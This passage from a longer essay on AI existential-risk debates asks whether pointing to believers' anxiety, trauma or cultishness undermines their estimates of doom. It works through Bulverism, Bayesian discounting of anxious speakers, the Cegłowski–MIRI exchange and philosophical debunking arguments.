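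He argues that nuclear war gave people a template for imagining how technology could end the world, and that decades of films from *Godzilla* to *Dr. Strangelove* kept it in their minds. He also argues that the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2008 financial crisis and defeats in the Middle East undermined the belief that democratic societies can manage change. Finally, he says that the internet gives rumours a huge audience, that frightening stories attract more attention than happy ones, and that companies have learned to exploit this.

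The commentary does contain some support for "they are not". James Lewis lists earlier alarms that he considers mistaken, including a 1964 announcement in the *New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine, and warnings in the early 1970s that the planet could not sustain four billion people. He also claims that nuclear weapons are the only technology built so far that could cause an existential catastrophe. He gives reasons, so he isn't quite as bad as Bulver. But neither reason is about how AI systems work, what they might become able to do or whether people could control them. When he discusses AI itself, he argues that automation creates more jobs than it destroys, which has little to do with extinction.

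His list of alarms is as weak a guide to extinction as Palladium's, and one entry weakens his own argument. He cites a pundit's 2019 warning that tens of millions would soon die in the next pandemic, and replies that Covid-19 killed seven million over three years. The pundit may have exaggerated the death toll, but a deadly pandemic did arrive.

The claim about nuclear weapons covers only what people have already built. The equivalent claim in 1944, that no technology had ever been capable of destroying civilisation, would have been a poor guide to the next twenty years. The people James Lewis criticises mostly fear AI systems more powerful than today's. His explanation of their fear also counts partly in their favour, because anyone who learned from nuclear weapons that a new technology can threaten humanity learned something he himself believes.

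Hamiel was just as dismissive of Coxon's prediction, but he gave reasons for doubting superintelligence and self-improving AI that readers can check. James Lewis gives readers much less to check. Even if his account of why people are alarmed is entirely accurate, readers would still need to look elsewhere for an argument that the alarm is mistaken.

### Trauma on LessWrong

The LessWrong dispute is harder to judge, because the writer who offered the explanation agreed that the danger was real. Michael Smith, who posts as Valentine, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops for the Rationalist movement. In June 2025 he proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that the community reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still felt basically the same.

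Valentine's explanation begins with his father's theory that people who can't face their own mortality project the fear onto the world, so that ordinary problems come to look like the end of everything. He suggests a variation, that perhaps many very clever people carry "preverbal trauma", pain from a time before they could understand that other people existed. An infant in pain cries to be held, and an adult who still has this pain sees the whole world as horrifying and tries to make others see the horror too. When the others agree that things are terrible, the adult feels heard but not comforted, so has to cry louder. A group of such people would keep making their picture of the future worse.

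Valentine says he isn't attached to the details and isn't sure anything of the sort is going on. He finds sound logic in the arguments about AI, had preordered Yudkowsky's book, and did not want anyone to stop their current work. He admits that if he is wrong, it might be hard for the community to prove it. Still, he expects that doom is "probably not as dire as it always seems", and that people may need to deal with their own pain before they can see the problem clearly.

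One commenter replied that the trauma theory was "too much like Bulverism for my taste". The commenter expected 2028 to look much like 2025, partly because one advance in the "AI 2027" scenario, in which models reason in an internal code instead of readable text, would be difficult to achieve. The commenter therefore shared Valentine's doubts about how quickly the crisis would arrive, and based them partly on AI research.

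Valentine answered that he did not mean to make everyone who disagreed with him automatically wrong. He wanted both sides to agree on signs that would show whether he was roughly right or simply wrong, and then check which had appeared. Another commenter still objected that the theory also implied that members of the group could not judge their own arguments. Many people outside LessWrong consider AI an existential risk too, and the commenter asked how their arguments could become wrong just because LessWrong's members had made the same ones.

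By Lewis's definition, the post is only partly Bulverism. Valentine does not assume that the danger is imaginary, and he proposes a test, which Ezekiel Bulver would not have done. But he does assume that the danger is smaller than it feels to the people who fear it. His evidence is mostly their desperate tone and their taste for horrifying thought experiments, such as infinite torture, at parties in the 2010s. People who had correctly concluded that they were in desperate trouble would probably sound desperate too.

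The theory can also explain away objections too easily. One person in the thread thought general AI might be a single insight away, but chose not to give the arguments. Valentine said he didn't know this person's reasons, but that the remark still looked like a possible example of the pattern he had described. He was tentative, and he had no argument to assess. But someone who can diagnose a claim without hearing the reasons for it will find many examples, whether or not the theory is true.

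Valentine's test does not solve this problem. A reply to the post pointed out that most people with short timelines, who expect very powerful AI soon, have in mind something like 2032 to 2037. The commenter estimated that 2028 is the wrong time to reconsider under about 80 per cent of the predictions on record. Valentine's theory and the view that the danger is real and due in the 2030s both predict that the community will still be alarmed if January 2028 arrives without a disaster. A more informative test would be whether the same people become less alarmed when the evidence about AI becomes more reassuring, since a fear that came from infancy should be slow to respond to a good laboratory result.

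### Where the objection runs out

Pointing out a genetic fallacy blocks only the conclusion that the claim is false. A listener still need not trust Ana's number, and Ana need not stay confident in it. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains part of this by distinguishing testimony from argument. A liar's testimony deserves little credit, but the dishonesty is irrelevant to whether the liar's argument is sound. If Ana only says "30 per cent", she is giving testimony, and her anxiety may affect how much weight it deserves. A listener can examine her premises instead if she sets them out.

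The origin of a belief matters more when it was the only support anyone had offered for the belief. Boudry observes that someone with a proof that there is no largest prime number can ignore how they came to believe it, even if they were drunk at the time. But he thinks belief in ghosts that speak through Ouija boards is different. Participants believe in the ghosts because the cup moves and spells out words without anyone seeming to push it. Scientists have found that people make small muscle movements without being aware of it, which explains the experience that was supposed to be evidence of a ghost.

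Klement describes a similar argument, in which people conclude that a claim must be true because its truth best explains why others believe it. Anyone may answer this argument by proposing a better explanation of the belief. Klement's examples are about morality and religion, but people reason the same way about AI when they say that researchers at the leading companies would not be so frightened unless they had seen something frightening. A critic who replies that these researchers are anxious, or that they learned to be afraid from one another, is not committing a fallacy. If the critic is right, the researchers' fear is no longer good evidence of danger and the argument fails, though any other evidence the researchers can produce is unaffected.

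Boudry goes further and argues that the whole idea of a genetic fallacy is flawed. If a friend claims that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you will stop taking the claim seriously, although it could still be true. In Boudry's view, few useful arguments are deductively valid, so it is unfair to demand this of explanations of belief. That is reasonable, but the friend's illness only removes his word as evidence. You conclude that nobody is tapping his phone because you also know that the CIA taps very few phones. If he had just defected from a foreign intelligence service, the same diagnosis would leave you much less sure. People disagree about AI partly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, leaving aside anyone's fear of it.

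There is also some support for keeping the term. *History and the Critique of Social Concepts* argues that many arguments from the history of a belief do commit the genetic fallacy, and that critics are wrong to assume a claim deserves criticism only if it is false. History may work better as a criticism of the concepts people use. Ball's complaint about the AI industry's myth of its own genius is strongest read this way. The history of that myth might persuade someone to stop thinking of AI companies as the natural authorities on AI, without changing their estimate of the danger.

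Lewis's rule that one must show that people are wrong before explaining why they are wrong also has a limit. His own examples are a triangle and a bank account, which anyone can check in a few minutes. Suppose his accounts are locked in a safe until next year, and he wants to borrow money today. His lender cannot check the sum. She would be sensible to ask whether he usually overestimates his wealth, but Lewis's rule does not cover how she should use the answer. Governments deciding how to regulate AI are in roughly her position, since they have to act before anyone can settle the question of extinction. They can still examine the available arguments, just as she can ask to see his payslips, so the unsettled question does not excuse a critic who skips that step.

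Identifying an argument as Bulverism also doesn't show that its target is right. Readers of Lewis's story know from geometry that the father is right. If he had claimed that two sides of a triangle add up to less than the third, his wife's reply would have been just as bad an argument, but he would have been wrong.

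## How much a speaker's temperament should change a listener's mind

Suppose Ana tells a listener that her p(doom) is 30 per cent but gives no argument for it. The listener then learns that she is anxious by temperament and has to decide how much weight to give her estimate. In *Bad logic, but good statistics*, Cook (2011) points out that a doctor and an accountant can both be wrong about medicine, but the doctor is more likely to give good advice. Cook adds that a statement is more likely to be false if it comes from an unreliable source. It is more likely to be false than the same statement from a reliable source, but people easily make the mistake of concluding that it must also be more likely to be false than it was before anyone made it.

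### What an anxious speaker's estimate is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, separates the two comparisons. Using invented numbers, let H be the claim that the danger is high, meaning that today's evidence, fairly weighed, supports a p(doom) of at least 10 per cent. The listener starts out 20 per cent confident that H is true. A speaker of unknown temperament gives a high estimate, such as 30 per cent, with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false.

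In a hypothetical set of 100 situations that look the same to the listener, H is true in 20. The speaker gives a high estimate in 16 of those 20 and in 16 of the other 80. H is therefore true in half of the 32 situations with a high estimate, so hearing one should raise the listener's confidence in H from 20 per cent to 50.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of H after the report = odds of H before the report × likelihood ratio

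The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if H is true divided by its probability if H is false, here 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 4, or a probability of 50 per cent.

Now suppose that the listener learns Ana is anxious, and that anxious people like her give a high estimate with a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false. It is as if, in every 100 cases, her temperament produced a high estimate in 60 and a low one in 10, and she followed the evidence in the other 30. She gives a high estimate in 18 of the 20 dangerous situations and 48 of the 80 others. H is true in 18 of these 66, or about 27 per cent. The likelihood ratio has fallen to 1.5.

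If her anxiety completely determined her answer, she would give a high estimate in all 100 situations. The ratio would be 1, and the listener's estimate would return to 20 per cent.

Twenty per cent is also the lowest this kind of discovery can take the listener. To go lower, the listener would need a ratio below 1, meaning that Ana was more likely to give a high estimate when the danger is low than when it is high. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, use a similar model and find that a wholly unreliable speaker leaves listeners with the belief they began with, and only a liar gives them a reason to believe the opposite. Anxious people are not liars in this sense, because they still raise the alarm when the danger is real, even though they raise it too often.

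A critic who was 20 per cent confident in H, heard Ana's high estimate, learned that she was anxious and ended at 5 per cent has therefore made a mistake, unless something else the critic learned accounts for the drop. If Ana had given a low estimate, the critic should have dropped to about 6 per cent, because on the numbers above H would be true in 2 situations out of 34. A low estimate from a speaker of unknown temperament also leads to about 6 per cent, so Ana's anxiety would not make her low estimate less reassuring.

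A listener who discounts high estimates from anxious speakers should also give more weight to those from calm speakers, though critics seldom mention this. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 describe a speaker whose temperament the listener doesn't know, so they are averages over anxious and calm speakers. For those averages to hold when one speaker in five is as anxious as Ana, calm speakers must give a high estimate with a probability of 0.775 when H is true and 0.1 when it is false. Learning that a speaker who gave a high estimate is calm should then raise the listener's confidence in H to 66 per cent.

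| What the listener knows about the speaker | Chance of a high estimate if H is true | Chance if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in H after a high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| Calm | 0.775 | 0.1 | 7.75 | 66% |
| Anxious | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| So anxious that she would say it regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Anyone who thinks less of Ana's 30 per cent because she is anxious should think more of the same figure from a placid colleague.

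A high estimate is also some evidence about the person who gives it. In this example, hearing one raises the probability that the speaker is anxious from 20 per cent to 41. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, study how listeners' judgements of a source and its message affect each other. The 50 per cent figure in the first row already allows for the chance that the speaker is anxious. A critic who infers from Ana's number that she is anxious, and then discounts the number for that reason, therefore counts the same evidence twice. To justify the discount, the critic needs separate evidence of her anxiety.

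Not every unflattering fact about a speaker should make a listener trust him less. Oaksford and Hahn discuss a politician who moralises about the family. Pointing out that somebody once saw him arguing with his wife is a weak objection, and pointing out that he cheats on her is a better one. Both attack his character, but the second gives a listener more reason to distrust him on the subject. The "Weirdo Argument" against people who fear AI is usually the weak kind of objection.

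The calculation also assumes that Ana's temperament is independent of H, so that she would be just as likely to be anxious whether or not AI is dangerous. That is reasonable if she has been anxious since childhood, but much less so if she became anxious after two years of work on AI. Suppose 30 per cent of people in her position would be anxious if H were true, and 20 per cent if it were false. Her anxiety is then evidence for H, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Combined with her estimate, it raises the listener's probability of H to 36 per cent, rather than the 27 per cent that her estimate alone would give. The desperate tone that Valentine attributed to trauma could likewise be evidence for H, if people are more likely to adopt that tone when H is true.

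Weak reports can also add up. If four people as anxious as Ana arrived at high estimates independently, their ratios would multiply to about 5, and the listener's confidence would rise to 56 per cent, higher than it was after the report from the single speaker of unknown temperament. If the four had become afraid by listening to one another, their reports together would count for little more than one.

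### Correcting an estimate and trusting it less

A speaker's temperament could distort an estimate by a consistent amount or by an unpredictable one, and a bathroom scale can be wrong in the same two ways. If the scale always reads three kilograms too heavy, an owner who knows this can subtract the error, and the scale is as useful as an accurate one. If the reading changes by several kilograms each time the owner steps on, there is no definite error to subtract, and the owner can only rely on the scale less.

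Suppose, for illustration, that Ana's anxiety multiplies her odds of doom by 2.5. (Multiplying the probability would not work, because anyone who began at 50 per cent would end at 125.) Her estimate of 30 per cent is odds of 3 to 7, and dividing by 2.5 to remove the effect of her anxiety gives 1.2 to 7, or about 15 per cent. Dividing odds is the same as subtracting on a logarithmic scale, which statisticians usually use for odds.

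A critic who really knew the figure of 2.5 would have corrected Ana's estimate rather than discrediting it. The listener could use the corrected 15 per cent as they would an estimate from a calm person with the same information. They would have no reason to also give it less weight, because the correction already accounts for her anxiety.

In practice a critic is unlikely to know the figure so precisely. If the listener knows only that anxiety multiplies the speaker's odds by between 1 and 6.25, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from about 6 to 30 per cent. The listener should then lower the estimate somewhat and also rely on it less. If it isn't clear which way the speaker's temperament pushes her, the listener should rely on the estimate less without adjusting it up or down. Studies of people who give such estimates are needed to find out whether temperament distorts them, and by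 how much.

Correcting Ana's estimate for her anxiety can leave a listener less worried than before she spoke, which merely trusting her less cannot do. A listener whose own p(doom) was 20 per cent, and who corrects Ana's figure to 15, has a reason to come down a little. That reason is Ana's own judgement, which puts the risk lower than the listener did once the effect of her anxiety is removed.

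The listener also needs to know whether Ana has already corrected for her temperament. She might have first estimated 52 per cent, remembered that she is a worrier, and cut the figure to 30 before telling anyone. A listener who then cuts it to 15 corrects the same error a second time.

### When Ana gives her arguments

So far Ana has given only a number. Her character should matter less once she also gives her reasons. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, explains why. He imagines that Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes. Arthur sensibly considers Barry's claim 90 per cent likely and Charles's 10 per cent. He then asks both for a full technical case with references, finds the two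 cases equally good, and checks the references, after which Barry has at best a slight advantage.

To show how this follows from probability theory, Yudkowsky describes a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When it runs, the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90 per cent, whether or not it is night, because the time of day affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Knowing whether the sprinkler is running "screens off" the time of day, which then gives no further information about the pavement.

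He thinks an expert's belief is related to the truth in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments persuade the expert. A listener who hears only the expert's opinion has to infer that good arguments exist. A listener who knows the arguments can skip that inference:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Temperament adds a second influence on what the speaker says, which another of Yudkowsky's examples illustrates. Two dice are independent, so knowing the score on one doesn't help you guess the other. But if you know that they add up to 7 and that the first shows 6, you know that the second shows 1. Ana's number is like the total, with her evidence as one die and her anxiety as the other. While her evidence is hidden, learning about her anxiety changes what a listener should infer about the evidence.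 If she shows the listener the evidence, learning about her anxiety no longer helps, just as you don't need the second die to work out the first when you can see the first.

If Ana's case for a p(doom) of 30 per cent were a proof, this would settle the matter. However, Yudkowsky's equation holds only if Arthur has the whole argument and understands it. Otherwise, Yudkowsky says, the speaker is uttering only "mystical syllables", and whether Arthur should believe them depends heavily on who is speaking. Yudkowsky also accepts that some reliance on authority is unavoidable, because an expert is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side and may judge a step in the argument by intuitions that took thirty years to acquire. He would give slightly more weight to a claim about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same claim from himself, but when he once found a small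 mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he could rely on the algebra instead.

Both limits matter a great deal for p(doom). The first is that arguments about AI rarely determine a number. Ana may explain why companies will build systems they don't understand, why such systems might acquire goals of their own, and why people might notice too late. A listener could accept every step as possible and still not know whether the result should be 3 per cent or 30. Ana reaches her figure by judging how likely each step is, and she probably can't put all of that judgement into words. Suppose the listener assesses the same arguments and arrives at 15 per cent. Ana's temperament has no bearing on that 15, because the arguments support it without her. But the listener has only her judgement as a reason to go from 15 to 30, so her anxiety is relevant to that difference.

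The second limit is that Ana has chosen which arguments to present. Suppose there are ten good arguments about the danger. Five support H, each doubling its odds, and the other five each halve them, so a listener who starts at 20 per cent and hears all ten stays at 20 per cent. An anxious person might notice and remember only the first five. If Ana passes those on and the listener finds each one sound, it seems the listener's confidence in H should rise to 89 per cent. Ana has said nothing false, and no amount of checking her arguments would reveal the problem. Knowing that she is anxious would help, because it would warn the listener that some opposing arguments may be missing. But the sensible response is to look for them, which will tell the listener far more than discounting Ana's arguments because she is anxious.

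Sometimes nobody has yet written the arguments against a view. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in the early or mid-2000s it would have been unreasonable to be highly confident in a "fast take-off", in which AI would go very quickly from modest abilities to overwhelming ones. The post says the arguments for a fast take-off had significant gaps, and their supporters had not dealt with many possible arguments for a slower one. When people later published such arguments, a number of readers changed their minds. A reader in 2005 could have checked every argument then in print and still missed them. This is a reason for caution about any new field, whatever the temperament of the people in it.

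### How people respond to personal attacks

Oaksford and Hahn tested whether people discount speakers roughly as Bayes' rule recommends. They gave 32 psychology students 16 short dialogues. In one, A says that after listening to a certain man he strongly believes that Ford cars drive better. B tells A to be certain that they don't, because the man "doesn't know the first thing about cars". In other dialogues B attacks a woman who recommends a company her father-in-law owns, a critic of some statistics whose own statistics are poor, and a scientist twice caught tampering with her results. The students rated how convinced A should now be, from 0 to 100, and then rated how strongly A had believed the opening statement.

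On a scale from 0 to 1, average belief in the disputed claims fell from 0.50 before the attack to 0.37 after it. It fell from 0.71 to 0.52 where A had strongly believed the claim, but only from 0.29 to 0.25 where A had strongly doubted it from the start, as one would expect if the speaker had never persuaded A of much.

Oaksford and Hahn report that their model accounts for 96 per cent of the variance in the averages. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they adjusted four starting beliefs by hand until the model matched eight averages. These starting beliefs represent what A believed before hearing the speaker, which the students never rated. The fitted values ran from 0.12 to 0.38, and in every case belief after the attack was still higher than the starting belief. This agrees with the rule that an attack on a speaker takes away only what the speaker had added, but it can't confirm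 the rule, because the starting beliefs came from fitting the model and not from the students.

*Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) examines the "ad Hitlerum" argument, which condemns something because Hitler was in favour of it. In the first two experiments, the researchers asked participants for the relevant probabilities and used them to calculate how convincing each participant should find the argument. In a third, they supplied the frequencies themselves. Participants' ratings matched the predictions well, even though the researchers had no values they could adjust to improve the fit. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on the opposite case, in which a speaker's expertise counts in favour of a claim. The ratings were broadly consistent with a Bayesian model.

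People also seem to find it hard to ignore relevant facts about a speaker. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatai and Oaksford (2015) conclude from an experiment on everyday arguments that people are extremely sensitive to whether a fact about a speaker is relevant evidence. They doubt that jurors could suppress this sensitivity when a judge tells them to ignore a witness's bad character, though they did not test jurors in a trial.

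A larger study is less reassuring about how people respond to personal attacks. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018) reports two experiments, with 439 college students and 199 adults. Participants read scientific claims, each with an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist who made the claim, or both. Attacks on the scientist may have reduced belief in the claims as much as attacks on the evidence did. This can be reasonable when a reader has only the scientist's word for a claim, because the reader loses the same support whether the scientist is untrustworthy or the experiment is bad. It would be a mistake if the reader had seen the data and could judge them, since the scientist's character would then add little.

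None of these experiments involved anxious speakers or predictions about AI. Their speakers were ignorant, compromised, hypocritical or dishonest, and most people have a fair idea of how such failings affect what someone says. They may know much less about how anxiety affects someone's p(doom). A listener who wrongly believes that anxious people would say 30 per cent regardless of the evidence can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still dismiss a useful estimate.

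### Cegłowski and MIRI

A dispute from 2016 and 2017 illustrates the choice between judging arguments and judging the people who make them. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb about the fear of AI far more capable than people. He asks his audience to imagine that strangers in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. They talk for an hour, and their case seems irrefutable. If you engage with their arguments, which he calls taking the inside view, you end up convinced. But you could also take the outside view, notice that they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult.

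Cegłowski takes the outside view only after giving eleven objections to the idea that superintelligence threatens humanity. Among them are that nobody has a clear definition of intelligence, that complex minds are likely to have complex motives, and that even Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier. He then opens what he calls "The Outside Argument" by asking what kind of person you become if you sincerely believe in the danger. He answers that you become grandiose, adopt a sort of religion, and may start to behave like the scheming machine you fear.

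Most of this is about what the belief does to people, not why they hold it. The distinction matters in the Bayesian model. Ana's anxiety lowers the value of her estimate because it would have made her say 30 per cent even if the danger were low. If believing in superintelligence had made her grandiose, the grandiosity would have come too late to influence the belief. Cegłowski might still be right that people like this should not run the technology industry, one of his main concerns, but that conclusion would be just as reasonable if their fears were correct.

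His best argument for the outside view is about the listener. In his twenties, he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home at night, and he sometimes had to stop under a streetlight because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was very easy to persuade. He also cites an essay in which Scott Alexander describes reading alternative histories by various cranks. Alexander found each one convincing until he read the rebuttal, which he found convincing too, and he eventually decided that he couldn't trust his own judgement on such subjects. A listener in that position can't tell a good argument from a bad one, so the speaker's character is still useful evidence to him after he has heard the argument.

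In January 2017, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which accepts that a listener should at first take into account that an idea looks cranky. But it adds that argument screens off authority. If one person who looks like a crank can give no good reason to expect UFOs in Greenland, and another gives good reasons to expect human-level AI within a century, a listener who has heard both need not care much how either of them looked. The response also points out that well-known computer scientists such as Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton took the subject seriously, so appearances were not all on Cegłowski's side.

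MIRI objects to arguments about character mainly because people can use them equally well against true and false claims. You can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but only the second claim leads to a contradiction. In Bayesian terms, mockery that is equally easy either way has a likelihood ratio of 1. The objection is right about mockery, but not about every fact about a speaker. If clowns get sums wrong more often than accountants do, knowing that the speaker is a clown helps you judge his answer, at least until you have done the sum yourself.

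MIRI also gives historical examples. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people relying on the outside view would have dismissed him, since hardly anyone in history could credibly have claimed the same. And nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on an impression of the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

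The first two examples are less decisive than they look, because in both the unlikely claim came true. Someone who bet against every inventor with a flying machine would have been wrong about the Wrights and right about almost everyone else. MIRI anticipates this reply and says that always missing the first success is acceptable when experiments are cheap, but a fatal flaw when they are not. That is a good reason to examine a warning of extinction carefully even if such warnings are usually wrong, but it does not make any particular warning more probable.

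The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the listener can judge the arguments. MIRI admits that some terms in its own case are vague, because researchers lack a good formal understanding of the concepts, and that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is a huge problem. Listeners who can follow the case despite this have little need to consider how cultish its proponents seem. Listeners as persuadable as Cegłowski says he is may be wise to ignore a brilliant argument for doom, but they should be equally wary of his eleven objections. If they can trust neither, they are left with whatever they believed about AI before they heard the arguments.

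## When learning the cause of your own belief should lower your confidence

A listener who distrusts Ana's 30 per cent estimate can go back to his own, but Ana can't, because the doubtful estimate is hers. If she learns that her anxiety helped to produce it, she has to decide whether to keep it, lower it or give it up. Philosophers have studied this kind of decision mainly for moral and religious beliefs. They use the term "debunking argument" for an argument that a belief deserves less confidence because of its origin.

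### The Waterloo pill

Richard Joyce, a prominent defender of arguments that a belief's origin can cast doubt on it, imagined in 2006 that one pill makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo and another makes them believe he lost (quoted in Sinclair 2018, *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*). In the story, you have always believed that Napoleon lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the "lost" pill. Joyce says this should undermine your faith in the belief and is enough to put it "on the dubious list", though it doesn't show that the belief is false.

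Napoleon did lose, so the pill happened to give you a true belief. But the other pill would have made you just as sure that he won, and you can't tell from memory which pill gives the true belief.

You could look up Waterloo within a minute and regain your belief on better grounds, but nobody can look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Anxiety also differs from the pill because it doesn't produce one particular belief. Joyce's second version is closer to Ana's case. A "concept pill" makes you form beliefs about Napoleon, and triggers in your surroundings determine at random which ones. He thinks these beliefs would be dubious too. An anxious temperament might similarly make Ana prone to fear something, with what she fears depending on her surroundings. If she had grown up during the Cold War, she might have feared nuclear weapons. But the triggers in Joyce's story presumably have nothing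 to do with Napoleon, whereas someone who becomes afraid of AI after reading about it has responded to at least some relevant information.

Many causes of a belief give no reason to doubt it. White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with an example: he believes that Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Pills, upbringing and temperament are causes without being reasons, but everyone's beliefs have countless causes like these, and most are no grounds for worry. Philosophers have therefore looked for a rule that identifies which causes should lower your confidence.

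### "You would have believed otherwise"

The philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that are true because of how the world is. He admitted that he did so partly because he had gone to Oxford rather than Harvard. *Epistemology of debunking* (2026), a teaching handout on White's article, reports that Oxford graduates accepted the distinction, Harvard graduates rejected it, and both groups could give reasons. Ana is in a similar position if, with Ben's temperament, she would have said 1 per cent.

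The proposed rule that you should doubt a belief if you would have believed something else had your life gone differently is too broad. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, tests it on two upbringings. A teenager in a devout Mormon society realises that he would have been just as confident of another religion if he had grown up elsewhere, and this does seem to cast doubt on his faith. But you would have believed that the earth is flat if you had grown up in a tribe of flat-earthers, and that is no reason to doubt that it is round.

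Egeland still thinks that a discovery like the teenager's should make a person pause. He also notes an argument by the philosopher Katia Vavova that learning of an irrelevant influence, one with no bearing on whether the belief is true, is sometimes evidence of error. The two upbringings suggest that this depends on whether the person can check the belief independently of the influence. People can check the shape of the earth against photographs and time zones, which don't depend on who brought them up, but the teenager has no comparable check if his only support for Mormonism is the confidence of the people around him.

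A second handout, *Epistemology of debunking II* (2026), describes a related distinction that White draws between two cases. In the first case, you are defending a claim when a brain scan reveals that your neural wiring leads to a box in your head with a coin tumbling inside. Experimenters poke the coin at random, and each poke changes your arguments and which assumptions strike you as plausible or obvious. Learning this should shake your confidence in the claim, however good your arguments seemed. In the second, you tossed a coin to choose between Oxford and Harvard. Chance then determined which arguments you met, but it did not interfere with how you assessed them, so White thinks you may still have good reasons for your belief.

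Ana's anxiety may have affected what she read about AI or how she judged it. Worry might have led her to pick up a book that she then judged as well as a calm reader would. Or it might have distorted her judgment, making each alarming step in the book seem obvious and each reassuring one seem naive. Showing that a calmer Ana would have given a lower figure doesn't establish which of these happened.

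White separates debunking from two things that often accompany it, reassessment and disagreement. In reassessment, the thought "I only believe this because of how I was brought up" prompts people to look at the matter again, and they change their minds on other grounds. Disagreement with equally able people is unsettling even if nobody knows why they reached the opposite view. White doubts that knowing the causes adds anything, because Cohen could always say that he was lucky to go to Oxford, where they taught the truth.

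Ana could likewise say that she was lucky to be anxious, since a cheerful person would have missed the danger. The handout's author finds this sort of reply no more convincing than the explanation by causes, understandably, since Ben can say that he was lucky to be cheerful. But luck doesn't always undermine a belief. In another of Egeland's cases, everyone has to wear lenses from infancy that make green things look some other colour. Through a manufacturing mistake, one person's lenses invert the colours twice and so cancel the effect. Egeland thinks this lucky person's beliefs about colour are justified, and even count as knowledge. Unlike the Waterloo pill, the faulty lenses let their wearer respond to the colours that are actually there. To claim this kind of luck, Ana would have to show that her temperament makes her better at telling large dangers from small ones, not just that it made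 her say "danger" when there happened to be some.

White also imagines that you and the other guests at Adam's party all believe some claim, and you later discover that Adam would have shot anyone who didn't. His policy explains why everyone there agrees, but not why you hold the belief. You held it before you arrived, and your reasons are as good as they were. But if you had become more confident after hearing that the other guests agreed, you should give up the extra confidence, because Adam's policy guaranteed their agreement. An organisation that hires only people who are already alarmed about AI is a milder version of Adam's party. If Ana works at one, she shouldn't treat her colleagues' agreement as evidence, but the hiring policy doesn't count against the reasons that made her apply.

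### Why the future makes a difference

The pill also suggests a different rule, because a chemist could completely explain your belief about Waterloo without mentioning that Napoleon lost. Joyce, as Egeland quotes him, holds that a belief's justification must be affected when we discover a well-supported and complete explanation of the belief that nowhere presupposes its truth. White examines a similar rule, called Relevance in the second handout, under which a belief is unjustified if you can reasonably think that its ultimate explanation doesn't mention the fact you believe in.

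White objects that this rule would rule out reasonable beliefs about the future. You reasonably believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunrise can't have caused your belief today. Egeland uses an example from the philosopher Shaun Nichols, in which someone's intentions and expectations can fully explain why he believes that he will go to work at eight tomorrow. Even if a rail strike then keeps him at home, his belief was reasonable when he held it. Joyce's principle also fails for false beliefs that people hold on good evidence, since their truth can't help to explain them. The chemist Lavoisier believed in the caloric theory of heat, and the fact that the theory was false does not by itself show that he was unreasonable.

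This objection is decisive for p(doom). A catastrophe in 2060 cannot help cause Ana's belief in 2026, and a safe century cannot help cause Ben's. Relevance would therefore make both beliefs unjustified, along with an engineer's belief that a new bridge will stand for fifty years. A critic who tells Ana that the catastrophe plays no part in explaining her fear of it is right, but the same is true of every forecast and the event it predicts.

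The handout raises a doubt about White's argument. A belief that the sun will rise tomorrow may be a special case of a belief in a general truth, and that truth may well help to explain it. But even if this defends the rule in the sunrise case, it does not help a critic of Ana much. Ana could also point to a general claim, such as that AI systems often pursue goals their makers did not intend, and say that instances of it explain her belief. The critic would then have to check whether the claim is true and whether it supports a p(doom) of 30 per cent, which means examining the object-level argument.

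White thinks Relevance seems so plausible because we assume that explaining a belief undermines it in the same way as explaining away the evidence for it. If you believe something on the basis of evidence, and somebody explains the evidence in a way that makes it irrelevant, your belief loses its support, as when a mechanic tells you that your fuel gauge is stuck. Explaining the belief itself would have the same effect only if you were treating your belief as evidence, reasoning that the claim must be true because you believe it, which people don't usually do.

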